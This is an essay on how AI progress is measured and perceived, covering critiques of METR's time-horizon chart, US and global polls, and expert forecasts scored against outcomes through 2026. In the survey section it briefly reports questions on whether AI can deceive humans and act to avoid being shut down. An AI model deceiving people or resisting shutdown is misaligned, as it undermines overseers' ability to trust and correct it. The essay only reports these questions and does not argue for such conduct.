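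Such tasks matter for forecasts because AI research includes many of them. Researchers must choose which questions to study and judge whether a result means anything. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these choices because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. A model could therefore keep improving at programming while people remain the bottleneck in research.

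Models' judgement has also improved somewhat. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness to them. That is a demanding standard, since they design evaluations for a living.

Two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR reused a set of conceptual arguments in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), alongside a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Repeating the same tests on each new model may eventually produce a trend, but for now the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that models are worse at these tasks than at coding,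 and better at them than they were last year.

### Objections to METR's tasks and human times

Witkin thinks METR's chart can't be trusted even for software. He argues partly that the tasks are unrealistic, and takes much of his evidence from METR's original paper. The tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that only the model changes. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin argues should have been the headline result.

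That figure is too old to show how current models handle messy tasks, since the best models in the paper had horizons of about an hour. The objection to automatic scoring has held up better. Project maintainers want more from a code change than passing tests, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later finding that they would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

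Witkin also worries that models may have seen some of the answers in training. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Seeing them would raise only some scores, and nobody knows by how much.

He mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR's original chart relied on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, by people recruited largely through its employees' professional network. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but one went only to the fastest person on each task. In a sample of recordings, people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

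METR's defence is that the trend matters more than the level. Even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, it argued, in under a decade agents would be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. ErnestScribbler's robustness check supports this.

Witkin replies that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. An expert can't do a one-minute task much faster than a newcomer, but may do an eight-hour task in one hour. If experts needed 5 minutes for METR's 10-minute tasks and one hour for its eight-hour tasks, the gap in length between the two would shrink from 5.6 doublings to 3.6. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then become 5.6 months, which is noticeably slower but still exponential growth.

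ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people were timed on the harder tasks, which would bias the trend in the opposite direction. Until someone times experts and newcomers on the same long tasks, the estimated doubling time could be too short or too long. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart contains no signal, because unreliable human times can't explain why newer models keep completing tasks that older ones failed.

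### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even if METR's tasks and times were perfect, they wouldn't show whether AI capability is growing exponentially. That would require an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. The Celsius scale is an example, because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Scores on a mathematics test don't form such a scale. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but isn't 50% better.

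The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024. Each extra 6 percentage points goes with about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress looks steady when plotted as a percentage and exponential when plotted in minutes.

Lewis suggests that the horizon's exponential growth may come from how long tasks take people. The time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a model that improved by equal increments of difficulty would have an exponentially growing horizon. For example, if a task is a chain of steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising that accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles the horizon to 138 steps.

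Treating minutes as capability also leads to odd conclusions. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which followed three months later, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if minutes measured capability, that one upgrade would be a greater advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

The ECI has a similar weakness, because its S-shaped curve determines how many points a given rise in scores adds, and other curves would fit the data about as well. Lewis thinks this matters little for the broad trend. He is more concerned that the 2024 speed-up may come from a change in the benchmarks. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply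 as the older benchmarks do. METR's task set also changes, from software actions that take seconds to longer tasks, near the point where its trend steepens. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it weakens the case that the accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other.

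*How to game the METR plot* makes the stronger claim that METR's S-shaped curve almost guarantees a steady doubling whenever a new model solves one more task. But the curve contains no dates and only converts the tasks a model solves into a time horizon. If new models had stopped solving more tasks, the trend would have gone flat.

Lewis's argument refutes the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every 3.6 months. It doesn't affect the ranking of models, or a forecast of when a model will complete tasks that take people a month, since that forecast is about the time horizon itself. It also means that a person who thinks AI is improving steadily and one who thinks it is improving exponentially may both be describing METR's data correctly, so the difference between their views isn't necessarily a perception gap.

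### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

People who use AI at work can also overestimate how much it helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR studied experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well, and compared tasks on which they could use AI with tasks on which they couldn't. The developers were about 20% slower with AI, according to Lewis's summary, but believed it had made them faster.

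These developers were a hard test for AI. Some of them worked on a project with 8 million lines of code, and they had background knowledge that METR's contractors lack. A model with a respectable time horizon when measured against newcomers could easily slow them down. Why they misjudged their own speed is harder to explain, though a developer who has just finished a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it. Lewis suggests that some of the benefit to developers may have been more pleasant work.

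The trial is a reason for caution about productivity reports based on impressions, including those from AI companies. OpenAI wrote in September that its data were consistent with many of its staff's impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, an impression similar to that of the developers in METR's trial.

METR's *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026 concludes that recent models materially accelerate developers. Lewis puts the measured gain at up to 20%, with many caveats. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to speed up the work. Many now also run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measures their output well. METR considers the original trial design unreliable for these reasons.

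In a newer study design, everyone does the same task, so participants can't hold back the work AI would help with most. In the pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so the pilot measures the gain from a better model rather than from using AI at all. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

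## What the public believes about AI progress

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In February 2026, 63% of US adults said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

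These answers reveal little about how fast people think AI is improving. Surveys about what AI can do now, or will be able to do by a given year, are more informative. They suggest that the public and AI insiders disagree less about today's AI than about AI in 2030, and most about their own jobs.

### "Too fast" in two polls

The shares in February and October are almost the same, but the polls treated unsure respondents differently. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure. If Pew had pressed its unsure respondents to choose, its "too quickly" figure could have been between 63% and 79%. The share of people who think so may have held steady between the two polls or fallen by as much as 15 points.

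About three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The gap may reflect politics, since President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down. Experience of AI is a less likely explanation, because Stanford HAI reports only modest differences between the parties in how often people interact with it.

Adults under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI progress than those aged 60 or over. Younger people also hear more about AI. In a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, 62% of those under 30 had heard "a lot" about it, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Noticing more progress may make people want it to slow down, but people under 30 also have more reason to worry about jobs because most of their careers are ahead of them.

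Support for slowing AI development depends heavily on the question. When Anthropic (2026) asked Americans to pick the three best ways to make AI serve humanity's interests, only 27% included slowing its development for safety. But in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published that poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

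### What people think AI can do now

Anthropic's survey also asked people how well they thought AI could already do each of 14 workplace tasks. The polling company YouGov put the questions to 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated AI highest at research, where 75% thought it was as good as humans or better, and lowest at service and support, where 44% did.

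It is hard to judge whether these ratings are too high, because "research" can mean looking up facts or running a scientific project. AI models gather sources quickly, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. A respondent who answered "as good as humans" could be right about looking up facts but wrong about running a scientific project.

Bryson Gillette tested factual knowledge more directly by surveying 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The survey asked whether AI already has each of 16 abilities, will have it within a certain number of years, or will never have it. Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and many gave the expected answer that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly assessed its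 ability to act to avoid being shut down.

The firm called a score of 8 to 11 "moderate" knowledge, and 61% of adults scored in that range. That is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the scoring only separates "already can" from every other answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would then average 8 out of 16:

| Correct answers | US adults | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
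| 0–7 | 15% | 40% |
| 8–11 | 61% | 56% |
| 12–16 | 24% | 4% |

Adults clearly did better than chance. But a person who knew only the four easy answers above and guessed the other 12 would average 10 correct answers and count as moderately knowledgeable.

The answer key is also open to dispute. No benchmark can establish whether an AI has genuine emotions, and the right answer to the question about running a company may change within a few years. The test covers AI's current abilities but not how fast they are improving, so a person could score 16 without knowing that progress had sped up since 2024.

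The survey's most useful result may be that people judge their own knowledge of AI poorly. Among high scorers, 35% said they had a working knowledge of AI, compared with 31% of moderate scorers. High scorers also used AI about as often as other adults.

Surveys can reach opposite conclusions about better-informed people depending on whether they test knowledge or ask people to rate their own. Bryson Gillette asked whether superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, will be developed or prevented. High scorers on the knowledge test were more likely than low scorers to expect its development (77% compared with 54%). But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely to expect it than those who claimed a basic understanding (59% compared with 70%).

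Both results, however, reflect more than beliefs about AI's abilities. Someone may think superhuman AI is possible and still expect governments to prevent it. Before answering, respondents had also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

### What people expect by 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between the public and insiders. The researchers asked US adults and staff at their own company, Anthropic, mostly the same questions. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from August 11 to 23, 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from August 9 to 12.

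One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each, people said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not companies chose to use it. Others concerned people's own work:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
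| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of hours | 75% of hours |
| With AI, a task takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Park reports that the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do. Since they disagree about 2030, they must expect different rates of improvement. A campaign that only showed the public what current models can do might therefore leave most of that disagreement in place.

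The two groups' agreement about the present doesn't extend to the last row of the table, which is about current work. Staff were more than twice as likely to report a fourfold time saving. It may be that both groups think AI can write a good report, but only staff do work in which that saves hours. The time savings are also self-reported, and METR's trial with experienced developers found that people's impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong.

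Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but could not answer "don't know".

Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults from September 17 to 24, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a five-point rise in samples this large. But this answer changed the most, so it overstates how much the public's expectations changed overall.

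The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It is comparable to a Nobel-winning discovery, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Alpöge worked with the model, so the proof doesn't show that AI can make such a discovery without a person. Still, with more than three years left until 2030, the majority who didn't expect this ability by then look too cautious.

### Other people's jobs

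US adults were about eight times as likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery as US workers were to expect AI to do most of their own job. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a related pattern, in which Americans expected AI to cause job losses but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear.

Wishful thinking is not the only explanation. A single success is enough to show that AI can make a great discovery, but to do 80% of a job, it must handle nearly everything that comes up. Many jobs are also largely physical, and someone who expects AI to transform science but not plumbing may be right about both. People also know the details of their own work, such as which customer needs a phone call instead of an email, better than they know the details of other people's.

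The comparison with Anthropic's staff has a similar problem. They work at a software company, and AI is unusually good at software, so the averages of 28% for the whole US workforce and 75% for Anthropic could both turn out to be right. Comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere, or its accountants with other accountants, would be a much better test of who is mistaken.

### How far to trust Anthropic's staff as a comparison

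Sacher and colleagues chose the staff because they build and use frontier AI every day. This experience is an advantage, especially for questions about unreleased models or the next few years, because staff may have seen abilities that outsiders will see only months later.

But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who doubt it are more likely to leave. Employees' income depends on the company's success. Their colleagues share their views and their employer was asking the questions, which may have made a sceptical answer feel awkward. These pressures don't show that the forecasts are wrong, but they make 91% agreement inside one company weaker evidence than 91% agreement among 1,334 people who had formed their views separately.

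The samples differ too. Morning Consult recruited from people who had signed up for online surveys, so its sample leaves out adults who don't use the internet, and weighting by age, income and education can't fully correct for that. Anthropic polled all departments but didn't weight the answers.

In LEAP, a panel drawn from many institutions, experts also predicted faster progress than the public on most questions. It is therefore fairly certain that the public expects slower progress than insiders do, but the size of the gap probably depends a great deal on which insiders the public is compared with.

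Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. This supports the view that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and largely agree about how that would affect unemployment.

### Why Pew's expert survey measures optimism

The most familiar comparison of experts and the public comes from Pew, which surveyed 5,410 US adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts from August 14 to October 31. It asked whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* for 2026 gives these shares who said yes:

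| Effect on | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

Podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's director of science and society research, Eileen Yam, describes a "night and day" gap between the public's perception and the optimism of AI insiders. The gap in optimism is real, but the question about jobs doesn't show what either group thinks AI can do. Neither people who expect AI to achieve little nor people who expect it to replace half the workforce will predict a positive effect on jobs.

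Experts are no more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on elections. They presumably know as much about AI when the subject is elections as when it is medicine, so the rows differ in whether people think powerful AI would do good in each area.

Pew's questions about jobs are partly factual, and experts don't always expect less disruption than the public does. Overall, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. For truck drivers, however, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may have been thinking of progress in self-driving vehicles. The overall figures therefore don't show that the public has a higher opinion of AI's abilities than experts do.

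The *AI Index* came out in 2026, but Pew finished interviewing experts in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. Both groups may have changed their minds during the two years of unusually fast progress since then.

### People who use AI and people who don't

Polls give different figures even for how many people use AI regularly. In Pew's June 2025 survey, more than 60% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. A few months later, Bryson Gillette found that 46% used AI tools at least weekly. Pew asked about interacting with AI, which can include recommendations or navigation, so someone who had never opened a chatbot could count as a daily user. Bryson Gillette gave examples such as ChatGPT and Claude.

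People who use AI regularly worry less that it will displace jobs. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day had this worry, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Anthropic suggests that experience may help people work with AI or may show them its limits. These explanations have opposite implications for the perception gap, since users who feel safer because they can direct AI still think it is capable, while users who feel safer because they have seen its limits think it is less capable.

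People who take up AI early may have been less worried about it to begin with. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their private lives. Nearly two thirds of this group called themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, and they were also more likely to be young, male and university-educated. To find out how using AI affects people's beliefs, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of non-users access to it and question everyone again later.

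People who use a current model heavily seem to think it can do much of their work. *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Of these, 33% said AI could do 30% to 60% of their work, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% said all of it. If the rest answered below 30%, the midpoints of the bands give an average of about 37%, which is more than the 28% of working hours that US workers expect AI to be able to cover by 2030.

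The comparison is rough because the people who use Claude are those whose work suits it, and a share of tasks isn't the same as a share of hours. The article's headline also overstates the result by reporting that about half of users say AI can do half or more of their work. The figures show only that about half put the share at 30% or more.

### Outside the United States

People in several Asian countries expect more from AI than Americans do. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% agreed that products and services using AI would profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years. Stanford HAI reports that people in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous about such products.

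Use at work follows a similar pattern. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly. The share was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and about half in most of North America and Europe. However, online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly young, urban and educated people, so some of the difference between countries comes from who answered the survey. The Nigerian sample, for example, was disproportionately urban and educated.

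These results do not show that people in Malaysia or China have a more accurate picture of AI. There is no agreed threshold for "profoundly change my daily life", and the answer depends on how quickly shops, schools and government offices adopt AI as well as on what the models can do. More than half of Ipsos's respondents worldwide said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but Bryson Gillette's results give reason to doubt such self-assessments.

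In Ipsos surveys in both 2024 and 2025, 11% of people worldwide said AI was very likely to replace their current job within five years, and 56% said it was not likely. The share who thought AI was very likely to change how they do their job rose only from 21% to 22%. Over the same year, by METR's estimates of the trend, the time horizon of the best models grew at least sevenfold. People who had expected such growth had no reason to change their answers, but most of those who hadn't expected it either didn't notice it or didn't think it affected their own work.

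## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how the predictions turned out

Between 2022 and early 2026, most experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would score on tests and how much AI companies would earn. Their predictions were furthest off in mathematics. But they were mostly right that AI would not yet have changed employment or economic output much. People who follow AI very closely predicted some of the 2025 test scores almost exactly.

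### Who makes the forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves into one. The headline year is when the combined curve reaches 50%, so even if that year is distant, the curve includes some probability of reaching the milestone in the next few years.

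More than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not release the results until September 2026.

LEAP panelists answer five or six questions about once a month. The respondents to the first three surveys were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. For questions about a quantity, panelists usually give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. Murphy and colleagues pay experts about $167 per survey and offer prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

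About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists took part. Those who responded were twice as likely as those first invited to have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI. They were also less than half as likely to work at a leading AI company. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results. The public sample is mostly people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, so its forecasts may be better than those of adults in general.

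In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held before ChatGPT came out, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Forecasts and outcomes on the same questions

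In October 2026, Todd compared LEAP forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

The table gives median forecasts. All come from the Forecasting Research Institute except the one for revenue, which Todd reports.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
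|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath top score, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath top score, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) top score, end of 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
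| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | similar to experts | – | 5.7% |

Every outcome has exceeded the forecasts or is on course to, which supports Todd's main claim. But the errors vary greatly in size.

The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was slightly off. The typical expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%, so the actual score was within the range they thought likely. The typical expert also gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed 93% more than four years before then.

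Todd writes that he had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. The LEAP question covered only 2025, 2027 and 2030, so 32% was probably his forecast for the end of 2025. If so, it was one percentage point above the expert median.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after LEAP's survey on the benchmark closed in December 2025. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030. Todd puts the top score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The test set had only 15 problems, so these scores correspond to five and eight problems solved. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, and none had solved more than one, according to a note published with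 the institute's report. The experts clearly guessed too low, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence of how far off they were.

The time horizon forecasts are more revealing because panelists made them in April and May 2026, only about eight months before the December date they were forecasting. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the medians of the other two groups.

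Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR estimated the same trend in March 2025, but by January 2026 it had published much shorter doubling times for recent models. At METR's November estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the figure would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year.

GPT-6 Astra has almost certainly passed all three medians. In April, the best 80% horizon was about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. If Astra's 40-hour horizon is its 50% horizon, the same ratio would give it an 80% horizon of about five hours.

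The forecasts for AI-assisted work were too low partly because they started from a figure that was too low. LEAP told panelists that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in September 2024, and the median expert expected that share to double by the end of 2025. The economists who produced the figure later revised their estimate, putting the midpoint for November 2024 at 4.1%. If the later figure of 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by about 40%, much more slowly than the experts expected. The revised estimate for 2024 is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6% that is wider than the gap between the forecast and the later figure.

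### Whether superforecasters did worst

Todd's ranking is right about the public. The public's FrontierMath forecasts were lower than the experts', and the gap was much wider for 2030 than for 2025. The median member of the public expected an AI model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2037, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

The median superforecaster, however, said 2028. Across LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the forecasts related to AI progress. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. On the questions in the table where both groups' forecasts are known, superforecasters did about as well as experts.

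Todd's claim fits the 2022 tournament much better. The tournament asked about progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). It also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI did so in July 2025. Across these questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

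Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 settled questions, because superforecasters did better on topics other than AI. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but superforecasters less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less technological change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

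Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale from the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

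Individual experts and superforecasters were also no more accurate on the tournament's settled questions than a simple formula that continued each question's current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians were not clearly more accurate than the formula.

### The miss in mathematics

According to Todd, the median forecast among researchers who answered ESPAI in December 2024 was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids, 21 months later, in September 2026. By October, Todd writes, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

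LEAP's experts did better in 2025, but they still gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. They gave 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and Todd's figure for 2027 was 7%.

These forecasts are hard to score because the prize rules make a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible, even now that AI has solved two of the problems. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the website Metaculus, had a median forecast of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It is also hard to score, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fail the first condition, since Alpöge worked with the model.

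ESPAI's date is harder to excuse because its respondents were predicting when AI would be able to do something, which doesn't depend on when a prize committee acts.

A minority of forecasters came much closer. A tenth of LEAP's experts put the chance for 2027 at about 45% or more. Many panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to the problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few public figures to predict such rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

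The errors in the mathematical forecasts are not independent, because someone who underestimated how quickly models would learn to reason would have been too low on the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems together. One event also doesn't refute a 10% forecast, since such events should happen one time in ten. Still, specialists in AI research made a large error in a field where results are unusually easy to check.

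### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Not every group was too slow. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, predicted AI's progress over the coming year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

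| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
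| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was nine points higher than the LEAP experts' and almost exactly right, although they made it months earlier. They may have done better because they follow AI closely. Expecting AI to transform the world soon apparently didn't help, since those who expected the transformation after 2030 were just as accurate.

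These forecasters overestimated how well AI would repair software and how much it would worry Americans, and they greatly underestimated revenue. The revenue forecasts were low partly because the survey quoted OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI estimates that even with the December figure, the growth rates many respondents assumed would have given forecasts of no more than about $19 billion.

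The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario puts 12 months away would take about 18 months.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, though its revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Whether progress on METR's 80% time horizon kept up with the forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 66% as fast as in the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as their model implied.

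The 65% also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse indicator. In July, they raised their own estimate to about 75% based on later data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own scenario, so the choice of measures deserves some suspicion, but they did report that their predictions had been too fast.

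By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI is speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario didn't expect for another five months, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR's range for the speed of progress was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and near the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be much smaller.

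Most of the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were too fast, while nearly all of LEAP's median forecasts were too slow. Even *AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. Todd points out that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The forecast period has four years left, and the forecast reflects everything that affects those jobs, not only AI.

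### Company leaders' dates

According to Todd, when AI company leaders promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. A prediction by Hassabis supports this. In January 2025, he said that a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, would be solved within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI, rather than his own company, solved it after 20 months.

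Several other predictions were wrong:

- Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code within six months.

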